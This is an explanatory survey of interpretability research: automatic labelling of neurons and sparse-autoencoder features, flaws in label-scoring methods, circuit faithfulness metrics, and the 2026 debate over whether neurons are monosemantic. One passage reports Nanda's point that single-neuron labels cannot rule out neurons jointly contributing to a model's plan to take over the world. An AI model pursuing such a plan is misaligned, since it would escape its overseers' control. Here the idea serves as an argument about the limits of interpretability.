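SAELens, an open-source Python library, trains sparse autoencoders and loads published ones. The research group EleutherAI has separate libraries for training (sparsify) and labelling (delphi). The labelling method comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which replaced the slow prediction of every activation with two yes-or-no tasks. In *detection*, a language model uses the label to predict which texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the language model classifies whether they fit the label.

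### A feature page on Neuronpedia

The website Neuronpedia has a page for each feature of many published autoencoders. Feature 24074 of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small is an example:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "terms related to the act of cleaning" | The automatic label |
| Method and model | `oai_token-act-pair`, `gpt-4o-mini` | OpenAI's prompt format and the model that wrote the label |
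| Hook point | `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` | The autoencoder reads the residual stream as it enters layer 8, counting from zero |
| Features | 24,576 | 32 for each of the 768 neurons |
| Dataset | OpenWebText, in pieces of 128 tokens | The text used to train the autoencoder and fill the page |
| Neuron alignment | 723, 372 and 113, each 0.5% | The neurons with the largest weights in the feature's direction |
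| Correlated neurons | 723, 162 and 113, each 0.11 | The neurons whose activations are most similar to the feature's |
| Positive logits | "liness", "cleaner", "ashore", "linen" | Tokens that the feature makes more likely |
| Negative logits | "yip", "sson", "uld" | Tokens that it makes less likely |
| Activation density | 0.026% | The share of tokens on which it is active |

The neuron fields show that no single neuron could replace this feature. The largest share of its total weight on any one neuron is 0.5%, compared with 0.13% if the weight were spread evenly over all 768 neurons. The density means that the feature was active on about 800 of the 3.1 million tokens used for the page.

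The logit fields deserve as much attention as the label. "Ashore" has little to do with cleaning, but it often follows "washed", just as "liness" follows "clean". The feature may therefore respond to the word "washed" in any sense. A user could check this by comparing its activation on "washed ashore" and "washed the dishes". The logits are estimates, because they are calculated from the feature's direction and the model's output weights, leaving out the effects of layers 8 to 11.

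Some labels are useless. Neuronpedia's GPT-4 Turbo label for neuron 2771 in GPT-2 small's first MLP block begins "There is no specific pattern" and then discusses "Neuron 4". That number probably comes from the prompt, which starts with worked examples. The neuron's page lists no score for the label.

### Different texts, different labels

Two years before OpenAI's paper, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had found a serious problem with labels based on top examples. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at neurons of the last layer's output, at the marker that opens each sentence. Neuron 221 appeared to have a different meaning in each collection:

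| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | They begin with a date and describe an event |
| Novels | A character takes out an object |

Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They also examined random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore not evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than a random direction.

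Their explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and that each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar.

These were layer-output neurons, which are less likely than MLP neurons to be individually meaningful, so the comparison with random directions might have turned out differently inside an MLP block. The dependence on the text is harder to attribute to the choice of neurons, because Gurnee and colleagues also found it in an MLP neuron in the smallest Pythia model. In a sample of 300 million tokens, that neuron responded to many different phrases, but in 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

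*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends the use of top examples for neurons that promote a particular next token. It argues that these neurons should behave more consistently than others, and reports that each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. It concedes that the examples could still be misleading if a neuron's highest activations occurred in only one kind of text. Using varied text is sensible for any neuron and takes little extra effort.

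### Do good scores mean good labels?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each label, and searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron. They measured precision, the share of words fitting the label that activate the neuron, and recall, the share of activating words that fit the label.

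The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. A neuron labelled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not magenta. Another, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, responded to "themselves" but not "herself". Labels assigned to random neurons got an F1 score of zero, compared with 0.56 for the real labels, so the labels contain real information. The labels tested were among the best of the 307,200.

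The test is somewhat strict on recall because it counts any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that these labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The low precision is more damaging, and OpenAI's scoring method could miss it. The neuron labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", for example, responds only to "2000". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always score perfectly, although half of the words it covers don't activate the neuron. EleutherAI makes the same criticism of its own scoring tasks when the counterexamples are random, and notes that the problem gets worse as features become more specific. Near misses, such as "1999" and "2001" for this neuron, would be better counterexamples.

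Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. They applied activation patching to GPT-2 XL, copying the activations of selected neurons from one prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is", into another, such as "The year after 2023 is", and checking whether the answer changed to 2001. Patching neurons selected by their labels was about as effective as patching random ones, except on tasks with numbers. Patching neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words was far more effective, and in the first layer the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

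This second way of selecting neurons is close to what NeuroX does. A ranking based on a few labelled words was much more useful for finding neurons to edit than a search through GPT-4's descriptions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the ranking used the test prompts. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing one neuron was enough, so even a perfect label for a single neuron might have failed.

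Part of the difficulty is that ordinary language is vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether a neuron for "pizza and related food items" should respond to mozzarella, or whether one for "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write labels in a programming language.

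### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Labels should score badly on a model with random weights, a test that some attribution methods had failed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) ran this test on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the layer outputs of trained models and several randomised versions, then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder and score the labels by fuzzing.

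For the largest model, the label scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores differed more for small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their label scores. Common measures of how well an autoencoder rebuilds the activations were also often similar for trained and randomised versions.

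The likely reason is that a random network still turns a word into similar activations wherever it occurs, because the word always enters as the same vector. An autoencoder can therefore find, for example, a "cat" feature with an accurate label. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

They also found that the entropy of a feature's activations over different tokens does distinguish the trained models from the random ones. This entropy is 0 if a feature responds to only one token and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if it responds equally to four. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random ones.

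A high average score shows that the labels match the activations, but a random network also has activations that a label can match. The label "cat", for example, is correct in both the trained network and the random one. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models.

### High scores without reading the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule can beat the language models that score labels. The rule ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token of a text is marked. Chen tested it on 500 features of GPT-2 small with fuzzing results on Neuronpedia. The texts that activate a feature are 17 tokens long and nearly always have the highest activation exactly in the middle, while the other texts rarely have a mark there. The rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating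 and on other texts) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. The rule still scored 0.880 with randomly placed marks in the other texts. Another rule, which only counts the marks and ignores their positions, scored 0.969.

OpenAI's scores have a similar weakness, because half of the excerpts were chosen for their high activations. In the miniature example with "2000", predicting the same activation for every token of the first excerpt and none for the second gives a correlation of 0.38, although this does not identify which token matters. OpenAI's published files list the five top excerpts first. On 400 neurons, a rule that marks every token in those five as active scored 0.227 on average, and GPT-4 with the labels scored 0.160.

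GPT-4 didn't get the excerpts in that order, so it can't have used this rule. Chen also didn't find that the flaws change which features score highest. One scoring model, Jev, ranked 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's texts and on new texts without the positional clue, with a rank correlation of 0.73. On the new texts, Jev's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it got the right labels and 0.013 when it got labels from other features. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

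This is the best evidence for automatic labels so far, because almost all of the score disappears when the labels are wrong. The control is also easy to add to any labelling program. Comparing scores between studies is riskier. Chen cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), who found that settings such as the choice of text affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did.

Random texts would avoid the clues, but they often contain nothing that a rare feature responds to. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If it is active on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. The label "Socrates" would then pass, and so would almost any other label for something that isn't in the sample.

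Zhang and Wang also question weighting all features equally when averaging scores. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the features with the largest share of the activations were systematically harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some they made up over 30%. A random sample of 100 features from an autoencoder with 24,576 has only a 4% chance of including any of those ten. Someone explaining a particular output should therefore check the labels of the features most active on that input, whatever the autoencoder's average score.

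## Neurons reconsidered as units of explanation, 2026

Researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to explain much. In a January 2026 paper, presented at ICML later that year, Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons because they compared autoencoder features with the output of the MLP block. They instead used the activations inside the block and a better scoring method, and found that neurons did about as well as features.

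### Scoring a circuit

Researchers can explain a behaviour with a group of connected neurons, called a circuit, instead of a single neuron. Formally, a circuit is a small graph *C* = (*V*, *E*) within the model's computation. The nodes *V* are units such as MLP neurons, and the edges *E* represent how strongly one node influences another. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.

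To test a circuit, researchers choose a measure *m* of the behaviour, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". They run the intact model, which gives *m*(*M*), and then run it with every node fixed at its average over a dataset, which gives *m*(∅). Fixing only the nodes outside the circuit gives *m*(*C*), and fixing only those inside it gives *m*(*C̄*). With each value averaged over the test sentences, the two scores are:

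Faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Completeness = (*m*(*C̄*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Suppose the intact model scores 3.0 and the fully ablated one 0.5. If the circuit alone scores 2.75, its faithfulness is 2.25/2.5 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 0.75, the circuit's completeness is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

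Redundancy is the reason for using both scores. Take two neurons, *a* and *b*, that are both 1 in the intact model and 0 when ablated:

| Output computed as | Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger of *a* and *b* | *a* only | 1 | 1 |
| smaller of *a* and *b* | *a* only | 0 | 0 |
| either of these | *a* and *b* | 1 | 0 |

The first circuit leaves out *b*, which could produce the output on its own, and the second can't produce it without *b*. A tool that reports only one of the two scores would accept one of these partial circuits.

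### Why the inside of the block matters

Arora and colleagues suspect that MLP activations work better because they form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages concepts to line up with individual coordinates. It does so through the nonlinearity, whose result depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the vector is first rotated by 90 degrees to (1, 1), the nonlinearity leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

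The MLP output has no such step. Each active unit adds its whole output vector, which has 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping one unit's contribution therefore takes one node inside the block but may take thousands at the output.

### RelP: gradients through a straightened model

To find a circuit, Arora and colleagues score every node and keep those with the highest scores. They first used integrated gradients, with ten gradient computations per input, then switched to RelP, which needs only one. They had developed RelP at the same time as Jafari and others, who published it in 2025.

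RelP computes gradients as if the model were linear around the current input. It treats three quantities as constants: the factor by which normalisation rescales a vector, the attention weights, and part of the MLP's nonlinearity. Llama's nonlinearity is *x* × σ(*x*), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. RelP holds σ(*x*) fixed. At *x* = 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying the ordinary gradient, 1.09, by *x* gives 2.18, which overstates the output. The RelP gradient is 0.88, and multiplying it by *x* gives exactly 1.76.

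RelP halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities, as in a gated MLP. For 3 × 4 = 12, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12 for each, or 24 in total. Halving the gradients gives 6 for each, which adds up to the correct total of 12.

The score of a neuron *v* is then its difference between two prompts, times this modified gradient:

RelP(*v*) = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the counterfactual prompt) × ∂*m*/∂*v*

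The straightened model is used only to choose the neurons. The evaluation runs the original model, so an error in the approximation can produce a worse circuit but can't inflate its faithfulness.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

The main experiment tested subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each example pairs two sentence openings whose subjects differ in number. In one template, the opening is just the subject, such as "The parents" (*are*) and "The parent" (*is*). The other three templates put words between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars" (*have*), or use relative clauses. For each template, Arora and colleagues selected neurons on 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

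With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, even though there are 3.5 times as many activations. Circuits of autoencoder features were somewhat smaller still. RelP eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position. MLP activations again did better in experiments without counterfactual prompts, and results from two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

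This result is strong but narrow. The nodes outside the circuit keep their average values, so they can still carry whatever the sentences have in common, such as the need for a verb. The 200 neurons account for the choice between singular and plural, but predicting the whole next word would take many more. The result also concerns only the number of neurons, so a circuit of 200 neurons could be as small as one made of features but harder to describe.

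The connections are much less compact. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, RelP reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues call this 10% of the candidates, though it would be 20% of the 500,000 they give as the maximum. A diagram with that many edges is too large to read, and they acknowledge that even the neurons are too many to interpret without grouping them.

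### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

For a more readable example, they turned to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and others at Anthropic had studied it in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders and found that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step before it answers "Austin". Cross-layer transcoders are separately trained networks that replace MLP blocks with sparse features.

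Arora and colleagues traced the question through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 257 with high scores. They used automatic descriptions of these neurons to pick out 23 and sort them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor α, where 1 changes nothing, 0 ablates the neurons and a negative value reverses their effect. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Intervening on any group changed the model's top answer, except for "state", which contained six of the 23 neurons.

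The groups match those that Lindsey and others found with a different model and method, which makes them more believable. But the researchers chose the neurons for their meaningful descriptions and picked one α between −4 and 4 for each group. The other 234 neurons also scored high, and the six groups don't explain what those neurons contribute.

A second test is more convincing because it covers 50 such questions and a single neuron. The neuron's description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases by varying α between 0 and 2. Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL in which changing one neuron was enough. The description covers only what activates the neuron, so the steering experiment was needed to show that the neuron helps the model move from a state to its capital.

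### What this means for NeuroX's neurons

By default, the neurons that NeuroX ranks are coordinates of the layer output, which isn't a privileged basis. In an invented layer with a four-number output, for example, one MLP unit responds to plural nouns and writes (1, 1, 1, 1), while another responds to past-tense verbs and writes (1, −1, 1, −1), so every output coordinate depends on both units.

| Word | MLP activations | Layer output |
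|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Past-tense verb | (0, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Other word | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

If the three kinds of word are equally common, a difference-of-means ranking for "plural noun" scores layer-output neurons 2 and 4 at 1.5 and the other two at 0.5. The ranking does not show that neurons 2 and 4 respond just as strongly to past-tense verbs, with the opposite sign. Zeroing either neuron would therefore disturb both concepts. On the MLP activations, the same ranking puts the plural unit first, and ablating that unit does not affect tense.

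The problem is likely to be severe in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 MLP neurons write into 4,096 coordinates, or 112 per coordinate. Even if each MLP neuron had a single clear meaning, the layer-output neurons would mix many of those meanings.

This objection applies less to the first NeuroX experiments, which used LSTMs. An LSTM applies a nonlinearity to each coordinate of its output vector, so its neurons form a privileged basis. This may help explain why Bau and colleagues could change the tense of a translation with one neuron. The group later applied the same method to BERT and its relatives and still called the coordinates "neurons", but these coordinates did not form a privileged basis. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech in BERT (400) may therefore partly reflect the choice of coordinates.

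Running the same rankings on BERT's MLP activations would show whether fewer neurons are enough there, which can't be determined from the Llama experiments. Layer outputs are still better for finding out what information is available at a given depth, because they also include contributions from the attention blocks and earlier layers.

### ConceptTracer: the same question with different statistics

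Work on ranking neurons against predefined concepts also continued in 2026. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) present an interactive application that scores every pair of neuron and concept. They write that, to their knowledge, Neuronpedia is the only existing application for exploring neural representations interactively, but this overlooks the first NeuroX.

Their first score, saliency, is the mutual information between a neuron's activations and a concept's labels, scaled between 0 and 1. It measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Unlike a difference of means, it can detect nonlinear relationships. Suppose a neuron's activation is −1 or 1 equally often when the concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. Both means are 0, so Probeless scores the neuron 0, even though the activation completely determines the label.

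The second score is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency over all *C* concepts:

selectivity(*i*, *j*) = saliency(*i*, *j*) / (saliency(*i*, 1) + … + saliency(*i*, *C*))

This selectivity differs from a probe's, which compares real labels with random ones. A neuron with saliencies of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04 for three concepts has a selectivity of 0.75 for the first. Adding 20 concepts with saliencies of 0.02 lowers it to 0.38, although the neuron hasn't changed. Knauer and colleagues point out this dependence, which means that users can compare these values only within one set of concepts.

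To test whether a score could be due to chance, the application shuffles the samples' labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data. Each shuffle keeps a sample's labels together, so concepts that tend to occur together still do. The test also corrects for the large number of comparisons.

Knauer and colleagues applied the method to TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, using emergency-department records and four tasks such as predicting death in hospital. The concepts were 660 diagnostic codes, from broad categories down to particular conditions. The model's 24 layers of 192 neurons give about three million neuron-concept pairs, so an uncorrected 5% threshold would pass about 150,000 by chance. After correction, under 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for specific concepts. One neuron in the first layer responded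 to disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance, but clearly less to volume depletion, a related diagnosis.

They also report that sparse probes missed some of the best pairs and conclude that finding them requires an exhaustive search. This conclusion follows largely from the design, since they define "best" as highest on their own two scores. The permutation test is the part most worth copying in other toolkits, although it shows only that an association is real, not that TabPFN uses it. The neurons are again coordinates of layer outputs.

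### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata made the broadest case for neurons as units of explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026. He had helped to establish that neurons are polysemantic, and had started OpenAI's project to label them with GPT-4. In the essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis, he argues that most of the evidence for superposition has been misread.

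Its best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote described it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes lower its activation.

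These examples support the new label, because "cat or car" doesn't predict a response to pool tables, but they don't show that the V shape is the whole explanation. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision of 30 October, which clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that they share the V shape. Comparing the neuron's responses to pictures of round-faced cats, plain V shapes and ordinary photographs would show how much the shape and the objects themselves each contribute.

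Cammarata's general explanation is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that develop from its earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron's meanings would be unrelated.

Some neurons seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs only because the observer doesn't know what the inputs have in common. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, gives the example of a neuron that responded to "pr", to web addresses in an encoded format, and to some Bengali. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali also contained "pr".

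The retrained versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence about what makes neurons hard to interpret. Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. With newer architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable, and the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret.

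### What the 90% counts

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. In a gated MLP, an activation is the product of two numbers, and the second can have either sign. If the first is 3 and the second is 2 or −2, the activation is 6 or −6. The neuron adds its output vector when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, so it makes sense to describe the two cases separately.

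Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have a single function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have a single function at each pole, and those two functions may differ. NeuroX's word lists and absolute weights don't separate the poles, so a neuron that looks mixed there may have a single function at each pole.

In 2023, OpenAI's project had counted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable. Cammarata has since re-examined that model and now puts about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the single-meaning group, as Hindustan Times reports. The criteria behind these figures differ:

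| Model | Share | What was counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's label accounts for over half of the variance in activations |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | about 70% | 500 random neurons | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | about 90% | Poles, in preliminary audits | One main job |

The first criterion appears in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which gives the count as 5,203 neurons. A neuron can easily fail this criterion and meet the others. Suppose a neuron detects only colour words, with an activation of 10 on "violet" and "pink", and 0 on "magenta", "green" and four words that aren't colours. If GPT-4 predicts 10 for all four colours and 0 for the rest, the correlation is 0.58, and the label accounts for only 33% of the variance. thezvi makes the general point that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are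 not directly comparable.

The two GPT-2 XL figures at least concern the same model, and with a sample of 500, chance could shift the 70% by only about four points. But we can't tell how much of the increase comes from better tools and how much from a more lenient criterion.

Cammarata acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the activation threshold. When weak activations are included, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to related topics such as other voyages and steam engines. The tool also wrongly counted several of that neuron's responses as unrelated, because it examined only the preceding text when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

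A deeper problem is that people find patterns very easily. Annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons, so a figure such as 90% is informative only if the same audit gives a much lower figure for random directions.

### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda thinks the essay uses too loose a definition of a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

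The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. Its history explains why it responds to "do it yourself", so a researcher studying how neurons develop could reasonably say it has one function. But someone who wants to edit the model needs to know that changing this neuron also affects sentences without "iy". The label "iy" leaves this out, even though the neuron isn't an arbitrary mixture.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from ICML's website, argues that researchers use at least five criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning. The unit may have to respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, fit a short description, play one causal role, or be hard to split into smaller parts. The V-shape neuron arguably meets the first criterion, while a neuron that responds to violet and not magenta fails the second. Because the same unit can meet one criterion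 and fail another, Cammarata and Nanda could agree on every activation and still disagree about the percentage.

Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were right. As Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Labels for single neurons don't rule this out, and the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs at a single token. Tracing circuits addresses the problem one behaviour at a time, and only for behaviours that someone thinks to trace.

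### The companion paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It examines how many functions a neuron has rather than whether it has one meaning. The method traces which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, then groups the cases that work in the same way into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

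Given only an AI agent's description of a neuron, a language model judged with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes this test fairly easy. For the Colorado neuron, passages about Utah would have made a harder test.

Two other tests are more demanding. In one, similar to OpenAI's second score, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with a language model's predictions of them. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that such a replacement could undo. In the other, texts written from the agents' descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A label that only summarised the top examples would be unlikely to produce such texts.

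### How sparse is sparse?

Tigges and colleagues also found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at any one moment raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron's strong activations matter most, and these are also the ones short labels describe best.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this figure comes from one model and leaves out the shared expert, a block that processes every token. With it included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The post then measures how many neurons 23 models need on each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%:

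| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number matters more to someone trying to explain an output. It differs from the 200 neurons for a verb because Arora and colleagues preserved one choice between two words and kept the other neurons at their average values, while these tests preserve the whole prediction and set the other neurons to zero.

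The post also warns that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly legal text might seem to respond only to "court", even if it also responds to tennis. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the model's own routing, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore comes from how the tokens are sorted. The post doesn't repeat this check on Goodfire's model, in which routing depends less on the token.

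testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies to both Goodfire texts with a related concern. One of the original aims of the field was to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, whereas any description of a neuron depends on the texts used to produce it.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most of this dispute is about what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, look at what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it contributes the same answer, "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automatic description of when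 the neuron is active doesn't include the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure doesn't count neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at different times. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A list of these neurons would therefore be readable, though no single neuron on it would be decisive.

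*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs are useful in practice. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so users who already have labels are still better off training a probe for detection.

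## How the toolkits are used and maintained

The best-documented uses of NeuroX come from the group that wrote it. In 2020 the group used the toolkit's methods to measure how many of a model's neurons a classifier can do without. In 2021 the group examined how grammatical information in a model changes when the model learns a new task.

### How many neurons can a classifier do without?

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied the 9,984 layer-output neurons of BERT and the same number in XLNet. To find neurons that duplicate each other, they recorded activations on about 44,000 words and calculated the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons. They then defined a distance:

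distance = 1 − |ρ|

Two neurons have a distance of 0 if they always rise and fall together or always move in opposite directions. Dalvi and colleagues used a clustering program to merge the closest neurons into groups until the distances reached a chosen limit. They then kept one random neuron from each group and trained new classifiers on those neurons. With a limit of 0.7, they could drop 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy over eleven tasks.

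They call the dropped neurons redundant, but a limit of 0.7 allows correlations as low as 0.3, where one neuron accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the other's variance. The result mainly shows that the classifiers had far more neurons than they needed, which fits the later finding by Fan and colleagues that even random neurons do well. A comparison with 1,500 neurons chosen at random from the whole model would show how much the clustering contributes. With a stricter limit of 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones. This makes sense because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it.

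The group also ranked the neurons for each task with Linguistic Correlation Analysis and looked for the smallest set of top neurons that kept 97% of the full classifier's performance:

| Task | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 290 | 280 |
| Semantic tags | 330 | 290 |
| CCG supertags | 330 | 690 |
| Phrase chunks | 750 | 660 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 30 | 70 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 10 | 20 |
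| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 320 | 400 |

The largest of these sets is only 7.5% of the model, but the sizes depend heavily on how much loss one accepts. In the group's other study from 2020, where the accepted loss was about half a point, CCG supertags required 1,500 BERT neurons rather than 330.

The ten neurons for comparing questions are also less surprising because, for the sentence-level tasks, the activations came from models that the researchers had already fine-tuned (trained further) on the same task. Fine-tuning had trained the network to encode the answer in the vector that the classifier received.

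For part-of-speech tagging, Dalvi and colleagues ran only BERT's embedding step and first two layers, which left 2,304 neurons, and then kept about 300 of them. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%, while the number of parameters that had to run fell from 110 million to 37 million. Across the four word-labelling tasks, skipping the upper layers made BERT 2.8 times as fast on average and XLNet 6.2 times as fast. Sentence-level tasks need the upper layers, so the models ran only 1.1 and 1.6 times as fast on those.

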